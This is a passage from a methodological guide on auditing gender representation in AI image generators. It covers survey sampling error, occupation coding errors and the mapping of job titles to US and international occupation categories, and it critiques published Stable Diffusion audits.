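Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the 2006 parameters describe the survey as it was in 1996. Heyde and McIllece (2024) note in *Standard Errors of Nonstandard Estimates in the Current Population Survey* that parameters of this older type "degraded quickly" and did not carry over well to other periods. In the bureau's own examples, the standard error for an estimate of 4 million unemployed men rose from 107,000 under the old parameters to 113,000 under those for 2015. Response rates have fallen a long way since 2015.

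A rough correction is possible. Standard errors grow with the square root of the number of people each respondent represents, so the rise from 2,100 to 3,500 over twenty years should make them about 1.29 times as large. The last column below applies this adjustment:

| Occupation | Workers | Published female share | 95% interval, 2006 parameters | 95% interval, adjusted for today's sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
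| Judges, magistrates and other judicial workers | 57,000 | 50.5% | 36.2–64.8% | 32.1–68.9% |
| Surgeons | 73,000 | 25.9% | 14.8–37.0% | 11.6–40.2% |
| Bakers | 277,000 | 62.5% | 56.2–68.8% | 54.4–70.6% |
| Carpenters | 1,178,000 | 3.1% | 2.0–4.2% | 1.7–4.5% |
| Registered nurses | 3,528,000 | 87.3% | 86.1–88.5% | 85.7–88.9% |

The number of judges is above the 50,000 threshold, but the table's figure for them is too imprecise to show whether most are women or men. The figures for nurses and carpenters are precise enough for almost any audit.

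The formula also fails when *p* is 0 or 100. It gives a standard error of zero, which would wrongly imply that the 0.0% for brickmasons has no sampling error.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' public database now includes standard errors for estimates from January 2026 onwards, according to the bureau's *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals*. Where the database has a standard error for a figure, it is preferable to one calculated from the 2006 parameters.

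### Errors the formula leaves out

The formula mainly covers random sampling error. It does not account for systematic errors, such as those that arise when households refuse to take part or workers are recorded in the wrong occupation.

Non-response has grown the most. The share of eligible households that gave no interview in a typical month was about 7.5% according to the 2006 notes and about 10% according to the 2018 guidance, and it had reached nearly a third by the year before November 2025. Its effect on the female share follows the same formula as the effect of leaving workers out of a source. If women are 10 points more common among the missing third than among respondents, the published share is about 3 points too low. Surgeons work long and irregular hours, so interviewers may well have trouble reaching them, but nobody knows whether this affects female surgeons more than male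 ones.

The survey misses more men than women, and more Black and Hispanic people than White people. The bureau partly corrects for this with population controls, which are independent estimates of how many people of each age, sex, race and Hispanic origin live in the country. It adjusts each respondent's weight until the survey's totals match these estimates. But the controls, like those for the American Community Survey, don't include occupation. If the survey is especially likely to miss men who work on building sites, the weighting restores the total number of men by counting other men more heavily, including office workers, and women's share of construction jobs stays too high.

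Changes in the population controls affect totals much more than percentages. The survey's adult civilian population rose by 5.1 million between 2024 and 2025, partly because the bureau adopted new controls in January 2025. It had risen by 1.6 million the year before. Women's share of all workers was 47.1% in both 2024 and 2025. But a revision can push an occupation past the 50,000 threshold, so that the table shows a percentage where it previously showed a dash.

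Coding errors, which put people in the wrong category, are a more serious problem for detailed occupations. In 1983, the economists Wesley Mellow and Hal Sider published a comparison of workers' answers in a 1977 supplement to the Current Population Survey with their employers' descriptions of the jobs. The two matched on detailed occupation for only about 58% of workers and on broad group, such as managers or clerical workers, for about 81%.

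Nancy Mathiowetz found something similar at one large company in 1992. When coders classified the employees' descriptions and the company's records separately, the detailed codes matched only about half the time. Agreement was much higher when a coder compared the two descriptions side by side, so the coding itself caused much of the mismatch, rather than employees misdescribing their jobs. These studies are decades old and used earlier classifications, and company records can also be wrong. They don't give an error rate for today's survey, but they give good reason to doubt small differences between neighbouring occupations.

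The effect on the female share depends on where the miscoded workers come from. Imagine that there are really 70,000 surgeons, 20% of them women, and 930,000 other physicians, 42% of them women. Coders put 10% of the surgeons among the other physicians, and 2% of the other physicians among the surgeons:

| Recorded as surgeons | Number | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Real surgeons | 63,000 | 12,600 |
| Other physicians | 18,600 | 7,812 |
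| Total | 81,600 | 20,412 (25.0%) |

A true share of 20% becomes a published share of 25%, even though coders classified 98% of the other physicians correctly. The risk of this kind of error is greatest when a small occupation is easily confused with a large one that has a different gender mix. The risk is much lower for registered nurses, who are 87.3% women, because the workers most easily confused with them are nursing assistants, at 86.9% women, and licensed practical nurses, at 89.9%. Even frequent mix-ups would hardly change the registered nurses' percentage.

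### The missing month and the changes of 2026

The 2025 averages leave out October because the shutdown stopped all work on the survey from 1 October to 12 November, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*. Interviewers did not ask about October afterwards, so there are also no public records for that month and no fourth-quarter averages.

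The November data were also affected. The survey brings in a new group of households each month, and the bureau kept to that schedule even though nobody had contacted October's new group. A quarter of the November households were therefore taking part for the first time, twice the usual proportion, and another quarter were returning after a long break. First interviews usually require a visit and take longer. The bureau extended collection to 30 November, but the response rate was 64.0%, the lowest on record. The average for the previous 12 months was 68.4%, and the earlier low was 64.9%, in June 2020.

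The November unemployment rate was noticeably less precise than usual. The low response rate multiplied its standard error by 1.04, and a weighting change required by the missing October data multiplied it by a further 1.06. The gap affects women's yearly share of an occupation much less. Even if that share were 6 points higher in October than in the average of the other months, leaving October out would lower the yearly figure by only half a point. Few jobs change that much with the seasons, although school and harvest jobs might. The missing month warrants a note on a 2025 reference figure, but the figure is still usable, and for surgeons the small sample is a much larger problem.

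The shutdown also delayed the new population controls for 2026. The bureau normally introduces them with the January figures, but this time it introduced them with the February figures, published on 6 March, and then revised January to match. January figures downloaded before that date are based on the old controls, a difference that matters mainly for audits of race.

### The British survey

The UK's Labour Force Survey has had worse problems. Its response rate had been falling for years, and when the pandemic stopped interviewers from visiting homes in 2020, the survey began to reach too many homeowners and too few renters. The Office for National Statistics then added housing tenure to the weighting. Tenure matters for occupation figures because waiters and care workers, for example, are more likely to rent than solicitors.

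By the third quarter of 2023, only about 17% of the sampled households were responding. The office suspended its estimates from the survey that October. It brought them back in February 2024 with new weights and the label "official statistics in development", which warns that their quality is still under review. The Annual Population Survey reuses these interviews, so it has the same weakness. Its estimates lost their accredited status in October 2024 at the office's request.

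The office has been developing a replacement, the Transformed Labour Force Survey, in which most people answer online. It planned to switch in 2024, but warned at the end of that year that the new survey might not be ready until 2027. As in the United States, moving the survey online may change the answers, so researchers should check which survey produced a figure before comparing it with one from an earlier year.

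In September 2022, Britain's Office for National Statistics announced that it had been putting some workers in the wrong detailed occupations since its surveys adopted a new classification, SOC 2020, at the start of 2021. It published corrected data in July 2023. Headline employment figures were unaffected because these workers were still counted as employed. But an audit that took the share of women in each occupation from the original files may have used wrong reference figures, and the only way to find out is to rerun it with the corrected files.

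### Breaks in series

A new classification can make the female share of an occupational category jump even when coders apply it perfectly. Statisticians call this a break in series, meaning that later figures are no longer comparable with earlier ones. The American survey changed its occupation categories in 1971, 1983, 1992 and 2003. In 1983, cashiers moved from clerical work to sales. That year's system differed so much from the old one that, according to the bureau's notes, historical comparisons are impossible without major adjustments. The 2003 change broke the series at every level of detail. An archived 2018 version of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Documentation* shows that the survey was then using categories based on the 2010 classification. The survey switched to the 2018 classification in January 2020.

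Comparisons over time can mislead when the occupational categories change. Women made up 34% of physicians and surgeons combined in 2011 and 25.9% of surgeons alone in 2025. Someone who compared these two figures would wrongly conclude that women had been leaving surgery.

For a fair comparison, the researcher has to recombine the 2025 categories. The table has 929,000 "other physicians", 41.7% of them women, and 73,000 surgeons. It also has 44,000 emergency physicians and radiologists, but shows dashes instead of percentages for them. The combined share of women would be 38.8% if none of those 44,000 were women and 43.0% if all of them were. The share of women among physicians and surgeons has therefore risen from 34% to about 40%, and the missing percentages barely affect that conclusion.

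The race figures also have a break in 2003, when the bureau first let people report more than one race and began leaving multiracial people out of its White, Black and Asian groups. The bureau estimated that this reclassification alone lowered the count of the White labour force by about 730,000 people and the Black labour force by about 240,000.

### Ways to get a more reliable figure

The simplest way to reduce the error for a small occupation is to pool several years of the survey. Neighbouring years share many households because the survey interviews them more than once, so five years contain only about 2.8 times as many different addresses as one year. Pooling five years would reduce the margin of error for surgeons from about 14 percentage points to about 9, whereas five independent samples would reduce it to about 6.

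A figure pooled over several years describes the middle of the period, so if women's share of surgeons is rising, the average for 2021 to 2025 will be closer to the 2023 share than to the 2025 share. Including years before 2020 would mix occupational classifications, which last changed that year. Where the published tables show a dash instead of a percentage, the researcher has to use microdata. Estimates from microdata won't match the published tables exactly, because since 2011 the Census Bureau has slightly altered people's ages in the microdata to protect their privacy, but the differences are well within the sampling error.

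Switching to the larger American Community Survey helps more, and its tables list a margin of error beside each count. Those margins still matter for small areas. In one local table from the American Community Survey's *Sex by Occupation for the Civilian Employed Population 16 Years and Over* (2026), the estimate for "Nurses, all other" is 497, with a margin of error of 582.

The table gives margins for the numbers of women and men but not for the female share, which the researcher has to work out. If *W* and *M* are the numbers of women and men, and *p* is women's share as a fraction, then approximately:

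margin of the share = √[ (1 − *p*)² × (margin of *W*)² + *p*² × (margin of *M*)² ] ÷ (*W* + *M*)

If a state has an estimated 1,000 (±700) female physicians and 1,700 (±850) male physicians, women's share is 37%, ±20 percentage points. These are 90% margins, so they need to be multiplied by about 1.19 before they are compared with a 95% interval.

Widening the category also increases the sample, but it only makes sense when the combined jobs have a similar gender mix. For brickmasons, an evaluator could use the 4.3% share of women among all construction and extraction workers, which is at least more believable than zero. Optometrists belong to "healthcare practitioners and technical occupations", a group that is 75.3% women. About a third of that group are registered nurses, so its percentage is a poor estimate for optometrists.

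When none of these works, the researcher can report the gap as a range. The table below uses the wider interval for surgeons, 11.6% to 40.2%. The table includes only the error in the official figure, not the sampling error from the pictures.

| Women in 100 pictures of surgeons | Gap from 25.9% | Range of the gap | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −17.9 points | −32.2 to −3.6 | Too few women |
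| 20 | −5.9 points | −20.2 to +8.4 | Unclear |
| 40 | +14.1 points | −0.2 to +28.4 | Probably too many, but not certain |

With 8 women in 100 pictures, the official figure is precise enough to show that the generator underrepresents female surgeons, but not whether it does so by 5 points or by 30. Ranking generators by how closely they match 25.9% would put one at 24% above one at 20%, even though the true share could be lower than both.

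## Match job titles in prompts to official occupation categories

Most prompts are harder to match than "surgeon", which has its own row, "Surgeons", in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 table. For "a cleaner", the possible rows include cleaners of vehicles and equipment (20.7% women), janitors and building cleaners (36.2%), and maids and housekeeping cleaners (86.4%). The choice of row can change the reference figure by more than 65 percentage points, far more than the sampling error in any of the three.

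### How official categories are built

Statisticians classify occupations by the work people do, not by their job titles. In the international scheme, ISCO-08, an occupation is a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are very similar. The scheme sorts occupations by skill level (how complex the work is and how much training it usually takes) and by specialization (the field of knowledge, the tools and materials, and what the work produces). For example, dentists differ from dental assistants in skill level and from lawyers in specialization.

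The American SOC also classifies jobs by the work performed. Its codes become more specific from left to right. In 37-2012, the code for maids and housekeeping cleaners, the 37 stands for cleaning and maintaining buildings and grounds. The last digit separates maids from janitors, whose code is 37-2011. Under the official definitions, janitors do heavy cleaning, such as washing walls and removing rubbish, and maids do light cleaning, such as making beds and vacuuming.

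A job title alone rarely contains enough information to choose between official occupation categories. When a woman tells a survey interviewer that she is a cleaner, the interviewer also asks what she does and what kind of business employs her. If she makes beds in a hotel, the coder classifies her as a maid. A prompt for "a cleaner" includes neither detail, so the researcher has to guess which workers the word refers to.

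Some job titles have two meanings. A "painter" may paint walls or canvases, and women are 11.1% of painters and paperhangers but 59.9% of artists and related workers. Other titles are narrower than the category that seems to fit them. "CEO" seems to match "Chief executives", but that category had 1.8 million workers in 2025, including the heads of small firms and public bodies. Women were 29.1% of chief executives in an earlier year, according to an occupation table on Hugging Face, but ran only about 11% of the 500 largest American companies in 2025. If a generator drew 20% of CEOs as women, it would underrepresent women compared with the occupation category and overrepresent them compared with the largest companies.

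A title can also suggest a gender when its category does not. The Hugging Face table links both "waiter" and "waitress" to one official category, "Waiters and waitresses", which is 68.2% women. A prompt for "a waiter" will probably produce a smaller share of women than that, at least partly because of the word, so "server" would be a fairer prompt.

An ambiguous job title doesn't always affect the result. People often call software developers programmers, and the official table has about six times as many developers as programmers. But women are 20.3% of developers and 18.5% of programmers, so comparing a model's output with either row gives nearly the same gap.

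### Cleaners and teachers

Suppose a generator draws women in 45 of 100 pictures of cleaners. The 2025 figures support four different results:

| Official category | Workers | Women | Gap for a model at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaners of vehicles and equipment | 396,000 | 20.7% | +24.3 points |
| Janitors and building cleaners | 2,341,000 | 36.2% | +8.8 points |
| Janitors and maids together | 3,733,000 | 54.9% | −9.9 points |
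| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 1,392,000 | 86.4% | −41.4 points |

Using the same pictures and the same official table, a researcher who chose the janitor category would report that the model shows too many women, while one who chose the maid category would report that it shows far too few.

The combined figure weights each category by the number of people in it:

(2,341 × 36.2 + 1,392 × 86.4) ÷ (2,341 + 1,392) = 54.9

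A simple average of the two percentages would give 61.3%, because it counts each maid more heavily than each janitor. The weighted figure of 54.9% is the better default for a word that covers both jobs, but it describes neither of them. It combines a mostly male job with a mostly female one, so it looks like the share for a balanced occupation.

The combined figure also depends on the survey. Data USA, a website that republishes government data, uses the American Community Survey for its occupation pages. Its *Janitors & building cleaners* page lists 2.24 million workers in 2024, 34.5% of them women, and its *Maids & housekeeping cleaners* page lists 957,000, 84.5% of them women. Both percentages are within two points of the other survey's 2025 figures. But the American Community Survey counts far fewer maids, which lowers the combined share of women to 49.5% and shrinks the model's gap from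 −9.9 to −4.5 points.

"Teacher" has a similar range. In 2025 women were 52.3% of postsecondary teachers, 56.5% of secondary school teachers, 79.2% of elementary and middle school teachers and 97.1% of preschool and kindergarten teachers. A model that drew 70% of teachers as women would be 17.7 points above the postsecondary figure and 27.1 points below the preschool and kindergarten figure. Women are 74.0% of these four categories and special education teachers combined, or 78.4% without postsecondary teachers, whom many people would call professors or lecturers.

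Published mappings can contain mistakes as well as debatable choices. The Hugging Face table matches "veterinarian" with veterinary technologists and technicians, who were 89.8% women, although the official list has a separate row for veterinarians, who were 64.2% women. A generator that drew 64% of veterinarians as women would match the profession but fall 26 points below the table's figure. The same table matches "cleaner" with cleaners of vehicles and equipment, who were 17.0% women, and uses "janitor" and "maid" for the other two cleaning rows. That makes sense within the full list, but it would mislead a researcher who copied only the row for "cleaner".

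### *Newer Is Not Fairer*

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared four generations of the downloadable image generator Stable Diffusion (versions 1.5 and 2.1, SDXL and 3 Medium). They wrote five prompts for each of 20 occupations, such as "a photo of a cleaner" and "a headshot of a cleaner". Each model generated 20 images per prompt, or 100 per occupation, for a total of 8,000 across the four models.

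DeepFace, a classifier program, labelled every image as a man or a woman. One of the researchers checked 50 images by eye and agreed with the program on 48. Gupta and Brown say the program detected a face in every image. But they had set it to return a label even when it found no face, so the labels alone can't confirm this.

The reference figures come from the Current Population Survey for 2023. The table sets them beside the closest official figures for 2025:

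| Prompt | Female share in the study | Closest official share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 16% | 17.3% (nine categories combined) |
| CEO | 31% | 29.1% (earlier year, from Hugging Face) |
| Surgeon | 22% | 25.9% |
| Pilot | 9% | 7.0% |
| Construction worker | 4% | 4.7% |
| Scientist | 48% | 49.4% |
| Judge | 34% | 50.5% |
| Firefighter | 8% | 5.1% |
| Mechanic | 4% | 1.8% |
| Programmer | 22% | 18.5% |
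| Nurse | 87% | 87.3% |
| Teacher | 74% | 79.2% (elementary and middle school) |
| Receptionist | 90% | 89.6% |
| Cleaner | 46% | 54.9% (janitors and maids) |
| Babysitter | 94% | 93.2% (childcare workers) |
| Librarian | 84% | 84.9% |
| Social worker | 82% | 83.6% (three categories combined) |
| Florist | 65% | none published |
| Hair stylist | 92% | 92.0% |
| Preschool teacher | 95% | 97.1% (with kindergarten teachers) |

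Men appeared in 76.4% of the images overall, with 77.0% for version 1.5, 77.3% for 2.1, 81.0% for SDXL and 70.1% for 3 Medium. The models showed women less often than the reference figures by an average of 27.1, 27.6, 31.2 and 20.4 percentage points respectively. The paper's summary gives the average shortfall as 20 to 46 points, but the 46 is SDXL's average for only the ten occupations that Gupta and Brown class as historically female.

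The largest gaps were for social workers (−62 points in both version 2.1 and SDXL, and −60 in version 1.5), hair stylists in SDXL (−61) and teachers in version 2.1 (−57). In such jobs, these models reversed the workforce's gender imbalance rather than exaggerating it. For example, women were 31% of the hair stylists in SDXL's images but are 92% of hair stylists in the workforce.

Gupta and Brown also report that newer models are more sensitive to wording. The standard deviation of the male percentage across the five prompts rose from an average of 9.6 points in version 1.5 to 13.3 in version 3 Medium. Much of this measured sensitivity could be noise. With 20 images per prompt, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points for a job that the model draws as a woman half the time, and about 7 for one it draws as a man 90% of the time.

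### How far the findings depend on the mapping

The figure of 46% women for cleaners combines janitors and building cleaners, whom Gupta and Brown put at about 29% women, with maids and housekeeping cleaners, whom they put at about 89%. Those two shares average to 46% only if maids are about 28% of the combined workers. Maids are 37% in the 2025 table, which would raise the result to about 51%. Data USA's smaller count of maids would give 47%. The 29% for janitors is also lower than the share in Data USA (34.5%), the 2025 table (36.2%) and the Hugging Face table (39.7%).

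The 48% figure for scientists covers all life, physical and social science occupations, a broad group that Gadhia and colleagues also used in their study of OLMo 3. About a third of its 1.86 million workers in 2025 were technicians, research assistants, or health and safety specialists. It also includes psychologists and urban planners, whom few people would picture when they read "a scientist". The five natural scientist categories with published shares, from chemists (31.1% women) to medical scientists (55.6%), are 43.8% women combined.

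Neither choice affects the comparison between models. If two models draw women at rates *a* and *b*, and the reference figure is *r*, the difference between their gaps is:

(*a* − *r*) − (*b* − *r*) = *a* − *b*

The finding that SDXL shows more men than version 3 Medium would hold even if every row in the mapping were wrong, as long as both models were evaluated with the same mapping, because the reference figure cancels out. The 76.4% doesn't involve official figures either.

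The average gap does depend on the mapping, but not by much, because each occupation contributes only a twentieth of it. Replacing the 18 reference figures that have a 2025 equivalent would widen each model's average shortfall by about a point and a half. A harsher test is to choose the rows for "cleaner", "scientist" and "teacher" that give the smallest or largest shortfall:

| Mapping | Average gap, 3 Medium | Average gap, SDXL |
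|---|---|---|
| Vehicle cleaners, chemists, postsecondary teachers | −17.2 points | −28.0 points |
| As published | −20.4 points | −31.2 points |
| Maids, medical scientists, elementary and middle school teachers | −23.1 points | −33.9 points |

The average shortfall would remain even if a researcher chose the most favourable rows. Results for single occupations are less certain. The four models drew between 1% and 18% of scientists as women, well below the share for every scientific occupation that has a published figure in the 2025 table. That table has no published figure for physicists, but Gupta and Brown put the share of women at about 20%. If "scientist" meant a physicist, the model at 18% would be about right and the one at 1% would still be far too low.

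For cleaners, the models' shares of women were 8% to 20%, which Gupta and Brown correctly note are too low even for janitors. But in their small test of GPT-image-1, an OpenAI image generator, 7 of 20 pictures of cleaners (35%) showed women. That is 11 points below the study's 46%, but 6 points above its own figure for janitors. Twenty pictures are too few to be conclusive, and more pictures would not show which row to use.

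The same problem arises with teachers. Gupta and Brown say they matched the job to elementary teachers, but the code they give covers all school teachers below college level. Their figure for the share of women, 74%, is closer to the 2025 figure for the whole education, training and library group (74.4%) than to that for elementary and middle school teachers. Version 2.1 drew only 17% of teachers as women, which is too low whichever category is used. The category matters more for version 3 Medium, which drew 55%. That is 24.2 points below the share of women among elementary and middle school teachers, 1.5 points below the share among secondary school teachers and 2.7 points above the share among postsecondary teachers.

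The mapping matters most to the claim that models deviate especially far from reality in "near gender-balanced occupations". The two examples are scientists and cleaners, and women make up about half of each only because Gupta and Brown merged categories with very different shares of women. The models show cleaners as mostly male, which exaggerates the male majority among janitors but reverses the female majority among maids. The largest deviations in the study are in mostly female jobs, not balanced ones.

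Gupta and Brown also count cleaners among the ten historically female occupations, despite the 46%. Men appeared in 57.6% of the images for those ten occupations. Without cleaners, the figure falls to about 54%, which is still a majority. For version 3 Medium alone, excluding cleaners lowers the figure from 45% to 40%.

### A procedure for matching titles

Researchers who choose categories after seeing the pictures can unintentionally influence the result. Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026), in *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, asked Midjourney, another image generator, for one picture of each of 67 job titles. It drew a woman for 11 of them. The researchers then matched those 11 titles to official categories and found that seven of the eight with a published share of women were mostly female. They didn't match the other 56 titles, so readers can't tell how many mostly female jobs Midjourney drew as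 men.

Kamali and colleagues also tried prompts that described each role without naming it. For a doctor, the prompt was "someone who helps people in hospital", which fits a nurse at least as well. The doctor's gender did not change, but the person depicted changed from a man to a woman for 13 other titles and from a woman to a man for only two. Kamali and colleagues conclude that describing a role reduces the generator's bias toward men. Some of the change may instead have come from descriptions that also fit other jobs with a higher share of women. Rewording a prompt can mean that it has to be matched to the official categories again, even when the researcher has the same occupation in mind.

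A careful audit could handle the matching in six steps:

1. Write the mapping before generating any output, and save a dated copy. If a prompt later turns out to be unusable, record the change and the reason.
2. Look up each word in the official title index. The Census Bureau's index lists about 30,000 job titles, and often gives one title several codes depending on the industry. The SOC also has a "direct match" file of titles that belong to only one category. If a word is not in that file, list every row that could reasonably fit.
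3. Have two people choose the categories separately, using the official definitions but not the female shares. Someone who can see that one row is 36% women and another 86% may prefer the one that produces the expected gap. The words on which the two people disagree are the ones that most need testing.
4. When a word covers several categories, combine them in proportion to employment, using headcounts from the same survey and year as the shares.
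5. Publish the whole table, with the prompt word, official title, code, year, headcount and female share. Gupta and Brown's codes and notes are what make it possible to trace the 46%.
6. Calculate every gap again with the plausible alternatives. If the sign changes, as it does for the model that draws 45% of cleaners as women, report the range and make no claim about direction.

More specific prompts, such as "a hotel housekeeper" or "an office janitor", often avoid the problem because each has a clear official match. But people also type "a cleaner" into image generators, and results for the specific prompts don't show what those people will get, so an audit can include both kinds of prompt.

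Researchers can also sort the pictures by setting. If 80 of 100 cleaners are mopping corridors and 20 are making beds, weighting the two official shares 80 to 20 gives a reference figure of 46.2%. This tests whether the model has the right mix of women and men within each kind of cleaning, but not whether it shows the mostly male kind too often, which could itself be part of the bias. The prompt may also affect how often each kind appears. Two of Gupta and Brown's five prompts put the person "at work" or "in a workplace setting", which suggests an office more than a private home.

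### Which occupations end up in the audit

Even with a perfect mapping, researchers must still choose which jobs to test. They tend to choose jobs with a strong gender stereotype because they expect to find bias there. In Gupta and Brown's list, only cleaners and scientists have reference figures between 35% and 64%. Large occupations in that range, such as retail salespeople (47.0% women) and cooks (43.7%), are missing.

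A model can't underrepresent women by much in a job that few women hold. If women are 4% of construction workers, a model that never draws a woman in that job has a gap of −4 points, compared with −87 for one that never draws a female nurse. The average gap therefore depends on how many mostly female jobs are on the list. Across Gupta and Brown's ten historically male occupations, the four models' average shortfalls were about 13 to 17 points, compared with 26 to 46 points for the historically female ones. An audit of the male jobs alone would also have shown almost no difference between SDXL and version 3 Medium.

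Requiring an official figure excludes more jobs. In Kamali and colleagues' mapping, "cheerleader" has no official category, and "model" and "florist" have too few workers for the bureau to publish percentages. Other categories have figures but no everyday name to use in a prompt. Examples are "first-line supervisors of office and administrative support workers", with 1.4 million people in the United States, and "managers, all other", the largest category, with 5.5 million.

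The remaining categories can cover a small part of the workforce. Those behind Gupta and Brown's 20 prompts cover about 16% of American workers in the 2025 table. They include judges (57,000) but leave out truck drivers (3.6 million, including delivery sales workers), cashiers (2.5 million) and waiters (1.8 million). There is no good reason to assume that an average over these categories holds for the other 84% of workers.

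Researchers also reuse occupation lists from earlier papers, as Wan and Chang did with the WinoBias list. This makes results easier to compare, but it also preserves the earlier choice of jobs and old figures. Women were 52% of editors in the 2017 data behind WinoBias and 63.2% in 2025. A familiar list may also make new models look better than they are. If developers have adjusted a model to draw more female doctors and CEOs because earlier audits criticized those pictures, its results for those jobs are weak evidence of how it depicts jobs that nobody has tested.

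Choosing jobs by their results also creates bias. Gupta and Brown tested GPT-image-1 on five occupations, which they selected after seeing the Stable Diffusion images and describe as the most stereotyped. Men appeared in 70% of GPT-image-1's pictures for those jobs, compared with about 84% for the older models. But for four of the five jobs, at least 80% of Stable Diffusion's images had shown men. A comparison on the jobs where one set of models did worst will tend to favour almost any other model.

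It is better to draw the occupations at random from the official table. The researcher can divide the table into bands by female share, such as 0–20% and 20–40%, and draw the same number of jobs from each, so that the sample includes balanced occupations as well as extreme ones. If the researcher wants to describe the whole workforce, larger occupations should have a greater chance of selection. The published table should still list jobs that were excluded because they had no everyday name or no published share, and give the reason for each, so that readers can see which workers the audit leaves out.

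## Use figures from more than one country

The prompt "a photo of a cleaner" names no country, but Gupta and Brown, like most researchers in this field, judged the pictures by American figures. People use the same generators all over the world, and women's share of a job can differ greatly between countries. Repeating the comparison with a second or third country's figures shows which findings depend on the American workforce. The researcher first has to confirm that the countries' statistics offices are counting the same job.

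### The international classification

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, maintains ISCO-08, an international classification of occupations. Badre (2022), in *Revision of the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO-08)*, lists three uses for it: comparing occupation data between countries, providing a model for national classifications, and serving as the classification in countries that have none of their own.

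The scheme has four levels, and each level adds a digit to the code:

| Level | Number of groups | Where a surgeon belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Major group | 10 | 2 Professionals |
| Sub-major group | 43 | 22 Health professionals |
| Minor group | 130 | 221 Medical doctors |
| Unit group | 436 | 2212 Specialist medical practitioners |

Skill level largely determines the first digit. Professionals are at the highest of four skill levels, technicians and associate professionals are one level below, and "elementary occupations", such as cleaning and fruit picking, are at the lowest. The later digits mostly reflect specialization. *International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO)* (2026), a reference table from JILPT, a Japanese labour research institute, lists ten major groups, including one for the armed forces. Soldiers therefore have an international code, although the American household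 survey provides no female share for them.

Even the most detailed level of ISCO-08, the unit group, puts surgeons together with paediatricians, psychiatrists and other specialists. A country that publishes figures by unit group therefore has no exact counterpart to the American 25.9%.

The American SOC is about twice as detailed as ISCO-08, with 867 occupations at its lowest level, and its 23 major groups are based more on field of work than on skill. It puts doctors and medical technicians in the same major group, whereas ISCO-08 separates them. Britain uses a different classification that is also called SOC. Like ISCO-08, it has four levels, sorts jobs by skill level and specialization, and uses four-digit codes for its most detailed level, so a researcher can easily mistake a British code for an international one.

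Finland's Classification of Occupations 2010 follows ISCO-08 much more closely than the American and British classifications do, and adds a fifth level for national detail. A researcher can usually get the international group by dropping the last digit of a Finnish code, but needs a crosswalk for American and British data.

### One category that splits in two

A crosswalk between American occupation categories and ISCO-08 can go wrong for cleaners. The American category "maids and housekeeping cleaners" includes people who clean private homes and people who clean hotel rooms. ISCO-08 has one unit group for domestic cleaners and another for cleaners in offices, hotels and other establishments. Most American janitors also belong in the second group.

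A crosswalk usually lists which categories are connected, but not how many workers belong in each. The researcher has to supply that number to calculate the female share:

female share of the international group = Σ(*n* × *a* × *f*) ÷ Σ(*n* × *a*)

Here *n* is the number of workers in each national category, *a* is the fraction of them who belong in the international group, and *f* is women's share of that fraction. The table applies the formula to the 2025 American figures for janitors (2,341,000, 36.2% women) and maids (1,392,000, 86.4% women). It assumes that all the janitors belong in the office and hotel group and that women make up the same share of hotel maids as of domestic maids.

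| Maids assigned to the office and hotel group | Women in that group |
|---|---|
| None | 36.2% |
| A quarter | 42.7% |
| Half | 47.7% |
| Three quarters | 51.7% |
| All | 54.9% |

If a generator drew women in 45% of its pictures of hotel and office cleaners, that share would be above the reference figure in the first two rows and below it in the others.

The two assumptions also affect the results. Suppose half of the maids work in hotels and offices, and women make up 80% of those maids but 92.8% of the domestic cleaners. The female share of the office and hotel group falls only from 47.7% to 46.2%, because the janitors outnumber the maids, but the female share of domestic cleaners rises by 6.4 points.

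Moving some janitors has a larger effect. ISCO-08 puts building caretakers in a separate group among the service workers, while the American survey counts some of them as janitors. If a fifth of the janitors were caretakers, and 5% of those caretakers were women, the office and hotel group would be 55.5% women instead of 47.7%.

Survey microdata often offer a better way to divide categories than splitting each one equally, which assumes proportions the researcher doesn't know. The American records include each worker's industry, so a researcher can put maids employed by private households in the domestic group and those employed by hotels in the other. Where the data don't allow this, the researcher should report the reference figure as a range.

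### The same code can cover different jobs

Two countries can use ISCO-08 correctly and still publish figures that are not comparable. For example, ISCO-08 has one group for nursing professionals, at the highest skill level, and another for nursing associate professionals, one level lower. Because nurses' training and duties differ between countries, one statistics office may put nearly all nurses in the higher group while another puts many in the lower one.

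This decision also affects any table that combines doctors with nursing professionals. In the 2025 American figures, women are about 40% of the 1,046,000 doctors and 87.3% of the 3,528,000 registered nurses. If all the nurses count as professionals, women are about 76% of the combined group. If half of them do, the share is about 70%, and if none do, it is 40%, the share among doctors alone. Two countries with identical workforces could therefore report shares more than 30 points apart.

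The word "professor" raises a similar problem. Americans often use it for anyone who teaches at a university, and Gadhia and colleagues matched it to postsecondary teachers, who are 52.3% women. In Britain and Finland it usually means an academic of the most senior rank. Women tend to make up a smaller share of senior academics than of all teaching staff, so the American figure would be too high for pictures of professors in the British sense.

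Differences in who counts as employed, particularly in farming and informal work, add to these problems because the classification applies only to people counted as working.

### What the international databases publish

ILOSTAT, the ILO's database, and Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, provide employment by sex and occupation for many countries. Their standard tables usually stop at the major or sub-major group. This is too broad for many of the jobs that researchers test:

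| Job in the prompt | Its sub-major group | Who else is in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Health professionals | Nursing professionals, dentists, pharmacists |
| Software developer | Information and communications technology professionals | Systems analysts, database and network specialists |
| General secretary | General and keyboard clerks | Office clerks, typists |
| Executive secretary | Business and administration associate professionals | Estate agents, buyers, insurance agents |

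In countries that count nurses as health professionals, a researcher who used the health professionals row as the reference figure for doctors would mostly be measuring nurses. Secretaries are split between two major groups, so neither row covers everyone a prompt for "a secretary" might describe. Choosing the row with the most familiar name could leave out executive secretaries.

Eurostat and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) also collect counts of doctors by sex from health authorities. Researchers should check whether these counts cover only practising doctors or everyone with a licence. For secretaries and developers, researchers generally need detailed national tables or microdata.

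Some national tables are much more detailed than the American one, which shows dashes for small occupations. Finland has a far smaller population, but its employment figures come from registers, so its tables can give a usable percentage of women even for very small occupations.

### Generated pictures and Finnish figures

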